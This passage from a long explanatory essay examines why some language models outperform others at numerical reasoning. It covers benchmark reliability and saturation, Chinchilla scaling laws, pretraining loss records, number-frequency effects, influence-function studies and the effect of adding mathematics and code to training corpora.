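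The repeat also shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test. Mistral 7B scored 48% on the 100 original problems when Mirzadeh and colleagues tested it and 38% when Długosz and colleagues did, although the second group tried to copy the first group's setup. The model version or some small detail of the prompt may have differed.

### Rankings at different levels

Some reversals have nothing to do with errors or leaks, because models can be good at different things. The benchmark on which GPT-4o did well at comparing weather records and badly at finding entries in them is called NumericBench. These are the accuracies that Li and colleagues report for four models on some of its tasks:

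| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number in a list | 41.7 | 47.2 | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| Compare numbers in a list | 30.6 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 31.5 |
| Summarize a list | 11.6 | 21.8 | 32.9 | 26.3 |
| Find an entry in weather records | 15.4 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 23.1 |
| Compare weather records | 64.2 | 35.8 | 29.8 | 35.8 |

Each task has 1,000 questions, so a difference of 1 or 2 points means little, but many of these differences are much larger. GPT-4o leads by 28 points on comparing weather records but is last by 10 points on summarizing lists, where it did slightly worse than guessing. Llama 3.1 405B is the best of the four models at summarizing lists and the worst at comparing lists and at comparing weather records.

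NumericBench tests more than number skills. The weather questions come with about 27,000 tokens of records, so a model may fail because it handles long texts badly. A summary question can ask for the average position of the 30 largest numbers in a list, which is a lot of work even for a person. Li and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models, which might have done much better. But the results rule out a single ranking of these four models by "numerical reasoning". CoT training also seems a more natural explanation for a lead in multi-step problems than for a lead in finding a number in a list.

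### Tests that still separate the leading models

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached a ceiling. GSM8K is saturated for the leading models, which Ni reports now score above 95%. At that level, the margin of error on the difference between two models is still more than a point, and some of the remaining failures may come from faulty questions. MATH-500, a set of 500 problems selected from MATH, is also close to its ceiling. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no score on it, though they may have left it out for reasons other than saturation.

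Models can still differ in mathematical ability when the top scores on a benchmark are saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives estimates of this ability on a common scale. Llama 2 70B, from 2023, is at −3.18 ± 0.32, and GPT-4o, from 2024, is at −1.40 ± 0.20. Qwen3.5 397B, from early 2026, is above 1.5. These gaps are far larger than the margins. Differences between models of the same period can be too small to matter, as with GPT-4o and Qwen2 72B, which is at −1.53 ± 0.21.

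FrontierMath separated the leading models for part of 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the benchmark's hardest level and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that level early in the year, so FrontierMath may soon stop separating the best models. Because it tests advanced mathematics, a model could also lead on it without being any better at reading a table or comparing two prices.

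Spreadsheet tasks are closer to everyday numerical reasoning, and the leading models still score far below the maximum on them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results for GDP.xlsx, a test where a model must follow the evidence through a professional's workbook and answer questions about it. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 30.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 29.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 23.1% and GPT-6 Astra 22.9%. A model can fail such a task without making a numerical mistake, for instance by overlooking a sheet, so these scores don't show which model calculates best.

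Ni's small isolated tasks are a better test of basic number skills, but Ni didn't run them on the newest models. Ni concludes that no single benchmark is enough and that none covers all the ways people write numbers. So it is easier to show that the newest models differ on some numerical task than to show which basic skill they differ in.

### When a gap needs an explanation

Before asking whether training caused A's lead over B, one should check that:

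1. The lead is larger than its margin of error, preferably calculated from the questions on which the two models disagree.
2. It survives a change of prompt, and someone has read a sample of the answers marked wrong.
3. It appears on problems written after both models finished training, or at least on problems that were never public.
4. Both models had the same chance to write out steps, think at length (which made a large difference for Gemini 3) and use tools.
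5. The claim names the level at which A is better, such as comparison or word problems.

Few published comparisons meet all five, but some gaps are so large that they would probably pass. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B are both base models with about seven billion parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Mistral led by 25.0 points on GSM8K and by 24.8 on GSM1k, with the same prompt for both models. With the second prompt, it led by 29.2 points on GSM1k. Luck, leaked questions, the choice of prompt and the number of parameters can't plausibly account for a lead that large and steady. Mistral 7B was the better model, at least for word problems of this kind, and the reason must be something in how the two developers built or trained their models.

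## How much text a model was trained on

Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 2 trillion tokens. Mistral AI never published the figure for Mistral 7B, so outsiders can't check whether more text produced its 25-point lead. Researchers can, however, test Premise 2, that a model gets better at numerical reasoning when it trains on more text of the same kind. More text does improve performance on word problems, but with diminishing returns, and a larger model can get the same benefit from less text.

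### Scaling laws

Researchers follow pretraining by watching the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all *T* tokens:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*

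Suppose the text is "96 ÷ 16 = 6" and the model gives the final "6" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is 0.69. It would be 2.30 if the probability were 0.1, and zero if the probability were 1. The average loss per token is also called log-perplexity.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. The best-known one is called Chinchilla, and researchers at DeepMind fitted it to several hundred training runs in 2022:

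*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks with more training text. DeepMind estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

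Because β is small, extra text helps less and less. Doubling the text always cuts the third term by about 18%, but that term is already small for a model trained on a lot of text. Doubling lowers the loss by 0.044 at 300 billion tokens, the amount GPT-3 was trained on, but by only 0.015 at 15 trillion tokens.

Text also costs compute. The usual approximation for the number of calculations in a training run is

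*C* ≈ 6*ND*

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Two of Meta's models show what this means in practice. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion:

- Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
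- Llama 2 70B: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

So the compute was similar, although Llama 2 70B had almost nine times as many parameters and Llama 3 8B was trained on more than seven times as much text. Their scores were similar too, with both base models solving a little under 60% of GSM8K. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how more text can make up for a smaller model. The size term is 0.17 and the text term is 0.08 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.08 and 0.15 for Llama 2 70B, so the predicted losses are close, at 1.95 and 1.92 respectively.

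More text can't make up for a model's smaller size indefinitely. Under the Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model's loss would never fall below 1.86, even with unlimited text. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach that loss after about 11 trillion tokens. Developers often choose the small model anyway because it is cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that the leading models get up to 100 times as much training as Chinchilla would recommend for their size.

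This is only an illustration. DeepMind fitted the formula to its own text, so 1.95 and 1.92 aren't the losses Meta measured. The two models also differ in more than the amount of training text. For example, Llama 3 learned from a newer corpus, and Ni notes that it splits numbers into groups of three digits.

### Many models, one corpus

Most examples of small models beating large ones have the same problem. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point to LLaMA-13B, which took less compute to train than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They attribute this to both more training tokens and better filtering of the text, so the example doesn't show how much the extra tokens helped on their own.

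Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture. The corpus was four parts English to one part Chinese. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, six in each language, including GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it. The prompts for these two sets of word problems contained a few examples with worked steps.

In the first experiment, researchers trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested every copy, and plotted each copy's score against its loss. The points for all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model late in its training and a large model early in its training did equally well if their losses were equal.

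Developers usually shrink the parameter updates toward the end of a training run, which lowers the loss, so an unfinished model isn't quite the same as a finished one. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, each with its own complete schedule. These had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Again, models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

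Scores on trivia, reading comprehension and common-sense questions rose steadily from the start of training. On GSM8K, its Chinese translation, MMLU and a Chinese exam, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Guessing on GSM8K gives a score close to zero because the model has to write the answer instead of choosing from a list. None of the 28 smaller models did better than guessing on these four benchmarks.

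This is good evidence for Premise 2. As the same model was trained on more of the same text, its loss fell, and once the loss was low enough, it solved more word problems. This also shows how an experiment could miss the effect of extra text. If two 1-billion-parameter models were trained on 100 billion and 400 billion tokens, both would probably score about zero on GSM8K, even though the second would predict text better.

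None of the 28 models had more than 6 billion parameters. A larger model should reach a loss of 2.2 with less text, so 500 billion tokens isn't a fixed threshold. The evidence that size and text are interchangeable is weaker for word problems than for trivia. The 28 smaller models all scored near zero on GSM8K, so the evidence that equal loss means equal skill on it comes only from the three large runs.

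Researchers disagree about what the threshold means. Some have argued that sudden gains like this one come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, so it solves the problem with probability *p*⁴. As *p* rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score rises slowly at first and then faster, from 1% to 6%, 24% and 66%.

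Du and colleagues answered by rescoring the two exams with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigned to the right choice. The threshold remained. But the exams are multiple-choice and involve no chain of written steps, so this doesn't settle the question for GSM8K, where the argument about steps seems strongest. The models may have been slowly improving at single calculations well before the loss reached 2.2. Du and colleagues suggest that a model may already have learned some patterns, such as addition, while still predicting the corpus as a whole poorly.

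### Why loss matters more than volume

If models with equal losses get equal scores, the amount of training text affects scores only through the loss. Premise 3, that A trained on more text than B, is then a poor guide to which model scores higher. A could have trained on less text than B and still have a lower loss because it is larger. Or A could have trained on ten times as much text and gained very little, because B already had trillions of tokens.

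The losses of A and B can be compared directly only if both come from the same text, because some text is easier to predict than other text. The way a model splits text also matters, since longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese press report on loss figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1, from March 2023, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026. Claude 1 isn't the better model, despite its lower loss. The two figures aren't comparable because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which Anthropic doesn't have.

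Du and colleagues also looked at published results for Meta's original LLaMA models, which were trained on different text from the team's own models. Scores again followed loss for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, except early in the training of the largest one. But they compared LLaMA models only with one another, and the tests covered question answering and common sense, not numerical tasks.

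Even on a single corpus, the loss is an average over all the documents, and tokens in calculations are a tiny part of it. A model could in theory lower its average loss by getting better only at predicting news articles. With a fixed mixture of text, predictions for all kinds of text seem to improve more or less together, which is presumably why the average loss predicted GSM8K scores so well. There is no reason to expect this when the mixture changes.

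### Which numerical abilities improve with scale

GSM8K mostly uses small numbers, so a model can improve on it without getting much better at arithmetic. Ni interprets the literature as showing that scale modestly helps models recognize and compare values, but that their skill at calculating often levels off unless developers change the architecture or the mix of training data.

Ni didn't run a scaling experiment. This conclusion relies on older studies that mostly vary model size, or model size and training text together. One found that arithmetic performance jumped suddenly at particular model sizes. Another, the benchmark collection BIG-Bench, includes number tasks on which larger models remained unreliable.

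OpenAI's GPT-3 paper compared models that were trained on the same amount of text and differed only in size. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time. The 175-billion-parameter model got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about 25% with four digits and 9% with five. Larger models calculated much more accurately, but even the largest did not learn a method that worked for numbers of any length.

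Much newer models have the same weakness. When Ni made the numbers in the small isolated tasks longer, accuracy fell by 29 to 36 points, to 40.2% for GPT-5.4, 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.4% for Gemini 3 at its lowest thinking setting. At its highest setting, Gemini used about 21 times as many tokens per question, and its accuracy barely fell, from 86.4% on the shorter numbers to 85.0% on the longer ones.

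One reason may be that text contains few long calculations. Small whole numbers, round numbers and dates are common, but worked multiplications of two seven-digit numbers are rare. Ni, citing BIG-Bench, reports that arithmetic accuracy correlates far more closely with how often the numbers occur in the pretraining text than with model size. More text of the same kind adds examples with rare numbers, but it adds easy examples in the same proportion. Developers who want a model to multiply long numbers more accurately would do better to generate examples of long multiplication for training.

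A larger corpus is therefore a plausible cause of A's lead if A is better at word problems. It is a weaker explanation if A's lead is in multiplying long numbers, though it may still contribute.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The controlled experiments used models far smaller than today's best. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures, which provide some evidence about the largest models. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress and base shared safety standards on it.

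The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation organization METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

Here are some of the figures that 机器之心 gives, with each finished model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

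| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all have a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

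This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who compared base models. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Equal loss probably means similar base models, but the finished models can still differ, and A and B are usually finished models.

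Outsiders have tried to measure how much recent progress lower loss doesn't explain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, using text newer than all of them. Ivanov adjusted the losses for tokenizer differences, then predicted each model's capability score from its loss and release date. At equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain was not explained by lower loss.

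Ivanov's result comes from a regression on 19 finished models, not an experiment, and the capability index isn't a test of numerical reasoning. One concern about OpenAI's record is that newer models may predict code better just because developers now train them on more of it. Ivanov's result helps with that concern because it was nearly the same with web pages as with code.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the figures may not correct for this. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, and the post describes this as doubtful but possible.

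According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI's models became capable of transformative work in mathematics once their loss fell below 0.8, and began to produce a stream of results on open problems at about 0.76. This resembles the GSM8K threshold at a loss of 2.2, though the two losses were measured on different text, so their values can't be compared. It is weaker evidence, because OpenAI was improving its reinforcement learning over the same period. Research mathematics is also a different skill from multiplying long numbers.

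### More text or better methods

A falling loss would support the common explanation only if more text caused the fall. The main explanations so far involve other causes. 虎嗅网 reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on an internet forum, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. The comment is informed speculation, but nothing in the record conflicts with it.

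None of this rules out more text. A larger training run usually involves more tokens, and the companies don't publish how many. The compute formula gives a rough limit, however. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, as 机器之心 reports from an Anthropic co-founder. If such a model used a trillion parameters for each token, it could have trained on at most

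*D* = 10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

which is hardly more than Llama 3 8B had in 2024. A smaller model could have trained on more. But a developer who stays under that limit can't keep increasing both size and text, so further gains have to come from somewhere else.

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of the date. If the loss fell at equal compute, the cause would have to be better methods or better text. If it fell only as fast as a scaling law predicts, the cause would be larger runs. Outsiders can't tell these causes apart without such a chart.

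Patel and Han come closer to separating the effects of data and models, but at a much smaller scale. They took public training corpora and model-building recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Because the training text varied, they couldn't compare losses, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better models as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

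Most of this gain must have come from which text the models were trained on, not how much text was available. The later corpora were far larger than the 2019 corpus, which had only about 9 billion tokens, but they were also much better filtered. These models were too small to train on very much text. With 10¹⁹ operations, a model with 300 million parameters can train on about 5.6 billion tokens. That is less than the 2019 corpus contained, so a larger corpus couldn't have given such a model more text to train on.

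## What the pretraining text contains

Patel and Han's results suggest that the choice of text can matter more than the amount, but they show little about numbers in particular. Two corpora of the same size can differ greatly in how many price lists, homework solutions and computer programs they contain. If model A's corpus had more of whatever helps with numbers, A could beat model B without training on more text.

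### Common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested three models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a corpus of about 800 gigabytes. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Because the corpus is public, they could count how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in it. They then asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50.

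For each first number, they averaged the accuracy over all the second numbers. They then ranked the first numbers by how often they appear in the Pile and calculated a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

Here are some of GPT-J's results. For the time conversions, the ranking is based on how often the number appears near the unit, such as "7" near "years".

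| Task | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right when the first number was among the most common, and at most 22.4% right when it was among the rarest. Even these rare numbers appear millions of times in the Pile.

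This does not yet explain why one model is better than another, because the comparison is between numbers within a single model. GPT-J may be better at multiplying by 10 than by 87 because of its corpus, but we can't infer from that whether a model with a different corpus would be better than GPT-J. Comparing GPT-J with the two smaller models doesn't answer this either, since all three learned from the same corpus.

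Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by. For example, 2 × 37 and 10 × 37 are easier than 87 × 37. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain even if every number appeared equally often in the corpus. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since converting decades to years only takes adding a zero, and GPT-J did it perfectly for both common and rare numbers. Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and that they may not have eliminated every confounder.

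*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) repeated the multiplication test on a family of models all trained on the same text in the same order, including copies saved during training. With four examples in the prompt, the 12-billion-parameter model's gap grew from 13.2 points after about 27 billion tokens to 75.6 points after about 300 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model's gap grew only from 7.8 to 12.8 points.

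The small gaps aren't reassuring, because a model that gets almost everything wrong can't have a large gap. As the larger models trained on more text, they seem to have learned to multiply by common numbers well before rare ones. But common numbers also tend to be easier, and a model would learn the easy numbers first even if frequency had no effect, so the new test has the same confounder as the old one.

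The link with frequency is harder to find for word problems. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) matches phrases in test questions with related phrases in the answers and counts how often each pair appears in the same document of the corpus. These counts correlated with the probabilities that the Pythia models gave to the answers on trivia questions, but there was no significant correlation on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models improve on such problems by generalizing. However, the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the result is weak evidence about how a model reasons when it succeeds.

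### Changing the frequencies

Digits are as unevenly distributed as numbers. According to Benford's law, which holds for many kinds of real-world figures, the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* is

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that the digits in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus closely follow this law. They then wrote a test in which every digit appears equally often in the correct answers, so that a model gains nothing by favoring small digits.

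The six open models that Shao and colleagues tested favored small digits anyway. In Mistral 7B's output, for instance, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. When the model made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small. They also found a small set of neurons (units inside the model) that strongly favored particular digits, and switching these off corrected some wrong answers.

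The neurons therefore cause some of the errors. The corpus plausibly caused the neurons to favor small digits, but this is an inference, because Shao and colleagues measured the digits in OLMo 2's corpus but tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which were trained on other text. Those corpora probably follow Benford's law too. But if nearly every corpus has the same skew, the skew can't explain much of the difference between A and B.

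Testing whether frequency itself matters requires changing it. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times larger, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's corpus. A model that picks the name it has seen more often would get this question wrong, but it would often get other comparisons right because large countries tend to appear more often.

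Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on natural text mixed with sentences that state which of two countries is larger. With unfiltered text, the models went through an early phase of picking the more familiar country. This phase became much weaker when the researchers selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. When they also balanced the comparison sentences, the phase nearly disappeared and the models learned the correct comparison earliest.

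Another experiment varied only the share of practice sentences in a fixed total of 1.1 billion tokens. At 0% and 0.01%, the models never learned to compare areas and ended up favoring whichever country came first or last in the question. At 0.1%, or about 1.1 million tokens, they learned the task, and at 1% they learned it sooner.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, because Chan and colleagues changed the content of the text but not the amount. However, balancing the countries meant choosing different documents, so the topics changed too. The practice sentences also had exactly the same wording as the test. Finally, comparing two areas requires only a remembered fact about each country and some number sense, not calculation.

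Larger models also needed less text to learn to compare areas. In the OLMo 2 models, which had no added practice sentences, the 32-billion-parameter model began to compare areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The two smaller models never learned to do so during the main stage of pretraining.

### Documents that show a method

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They started with a model's answer and looked for the documents that had made the answer more likely. The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the result with a formula:

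influence = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* describes how the loss on the document changes as each parameter changes. The minus sign is there because training on the document pushes the parameters in the opposite direction to ∇*L*. *H* is a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for some parameters moving more easily than others. ∇*f* describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with the parameters. If the result is positive, giving the document more weight in training should make the answer more probable.

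Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million documents from the pretraining corpus, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each answer. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics questions, writing out its steps for the mathematics questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved simple equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points.

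If the models were recalling answers, documents containing 7 − 4 = 3 or 3 × 7 = 21 should have ranked near the top. The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematics questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer among them only twice for the smaller model, both times with the steps in separate documents, and never for the larger one. They did find steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents that ranked lower, so the steps weren't simply absent from the sample.

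Documents that showed how to do the calculation ranked highly. A formula or program for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers.

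The five million documents were only a sample, which may have left out more influential ones. The method also ignores fine-tuning and relies on several approximations. However, in a smaller-scale check, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a set of fine-tuning data and trained again, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones. The scores measure the probability of the whole written answer, and some of the correlation between questions came from how the steps were formatted.

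Razeghi and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this one, but both can be right. GPT-J had to give a product like 23 × 18 immediately, whereas the Command R models could break a problem into steps with very small numbers. A model that writes "3 × 7 = 21" must still have learned that fact, but such facts are common in any large corpus. The method for finding a slope is rarer, so perhaps the contents of a corpus matter more there.

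### Adding mathematics

If the documents that matter most are those that show methods, a few billion tokens of mathematics could improve numerical reasoning more than trillions of tokens of ordinary web pages. Developers can test this by continuing an existing model's pretraining on mathematics. Google's Minerva (2022) and DeepSeekMath (2024) are well-known early examples, and the practice is now a normal part of mid-training.

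*PRISM* (2026) gives scores before and after such training for Granite-4 Micro, a model with 3 billion parameters. Every row after the first comes from training on a mixture of mathematics and code:

| Extra tokens (billions) | Mathematics average | Code average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.28 | 1.26 | 66.01 |
| 10.49 | 40.21 | 9.59 | 63.45 |
| 15.73 | 42.07 | 9.02 | 63.24 |
| 26.21 | 42.22 | 8.69 | 63.28 |
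| 31.46 | 42.42 | 7.62 | 63.16 |

The first 10.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Llama 3 8B trained on, added 13.9 points in mathematics, and the next 21 billion added only 2.2. The general average fell by almost three points, so the gain in mathematics wasn't part of an overall improvement from longer training. The content of the text is by far the most likely cause, although the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the mathematics and how much from the code.

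Some of the gain may also come from the kind of text classed as mathematics in these mixtures. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics data for OLMo 2's mid-training, almost all of it synthetic. The largest part, TinyGSM-MIND (6.5 billion tokens), is based on problems in the style of GSM8K, so training on it also gives the model practice for that test.

A comparison of finished models suggests that such gains can be narrow. Ettinger and colleagues kept one benchmark, DeepMind Math, out of Olmo 3's development and ran it only at the end. It is the collection from which Shao and colleagues adapted most of their questions, such as multiplying 13,862 by 0.5 or finding the next number in a sequence. These are some of the base models' scores:

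| Model | GSM8K (%) | DeepMind Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 75.5 | 23.7 |
| Gaperon 8B | 30.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5 | 47.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 80.6 | 29.6 |
| Gaperon 24B | 33.3 | 28.3 |

The smaller Olmo 3 leads Gaperon 8B by 45 points on GSM8K word problems but trails it by 10 on DeepMind Math. The larger Olmo 3 leads the larger Gaperon by 47 points on word problems but by only about one point on DeepMind Math. These results are what one would expect if Olmo 3's mid-training mostly taught it to solve word problems. They aren't strong evidence, though, because Gaperon may have trained on something that resembles DeepMind Math or had trouble with GSM8K's format. Qwen3 8B is ahead on both tests, so improving one skill doesn't have to weaken the other.

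Developers now add this kind of text before mid-training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the contents of a pretraining corpus of about 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Code makes up 14.6% of the corpus, and mathematics in instruction-tuning format, presumably problems with solutions, makes up another 4.1%. The mathematics consists of 191 billion tokens repeated five times, or about 953 billion, which is more than three times the total GPT-3 trained on.

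If the solutions in a corpus like this include steps, training a model on more of this text also gives it more CoT training. The two parts of the common explanation then overlap, and we can't tell how much of A's lead comes from each without knowing what its corpus contained.

The order of the text seems to matter less than its content. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) arranged ordinary text from simple to complex vocabulary and mixed in mathematics and code separately. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss on mathematics fell only from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte, while the loss on general text rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

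### Adding code

Code is a plausible source of numerical skill because a program spells out a method step by step. Ruis and colleagues' rankings fit this idea. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming, appeared among the most influential documents for mathematics questions about ten times as often as expected by chance. Other sources of code appeared about twice as often as expected by chance. However, code was similarly common among the documents that made the answers less probable, so its influence seems to be strong but not always helpful.

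*A Survey on Large Language Models* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025) discusses a more specific hypothesis, that models can write a useful chain of thought because their pretraining text included code. The usual argument for it is that some models with 175 billion parameters gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting, while some smaller models trained on code benefited. If so, size alone isn't enough to make the prompting work.

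That argument doesn't establish that code explains the difference, because its models came from different developers or different stages of development and could also differ in instruction tuning and in the rest of their text. Size clearly plays some part too. Matarazzo and Torlone note that CoT prompting helped variants of Google's PaLM and LaMDA mainly when they had more than 60 billion parameters. A proper test would be to train two models on equal amounts of text, one with code and one without, and give both the same worked examples in the prompt.

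*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison closer to this, though it starts from a model that has already finished pretraining. The developers of Steerling-8B trained copies of the model on four mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. One mixture was heavy in mathematics, one was balanced, one was the balanced mixture with extra code, and one was only code. Every mixture except the code-only one improved the model substantially. Only the balanced mixture with extra code raised the score on every benchmark, and the developers chose it for the full run.

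Code seems to work better as an addition to other text than as a replacement for it. Training started from the same model and used the same number of tokens each time, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether code in the original pretraining would have a larger effect than code added at the end.

Being good at code doesn't guarantee a high score in mathematics either. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison of larger base models, Seed 36B had the best average on code, at 54.9, but solved only 26.9% of GSM8K. The low GSM8K score may well be due to the format of its answers, since it scored 31.3% on DeepMind Math, slightly above Olmo 3 32B.

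### Language without mathematics

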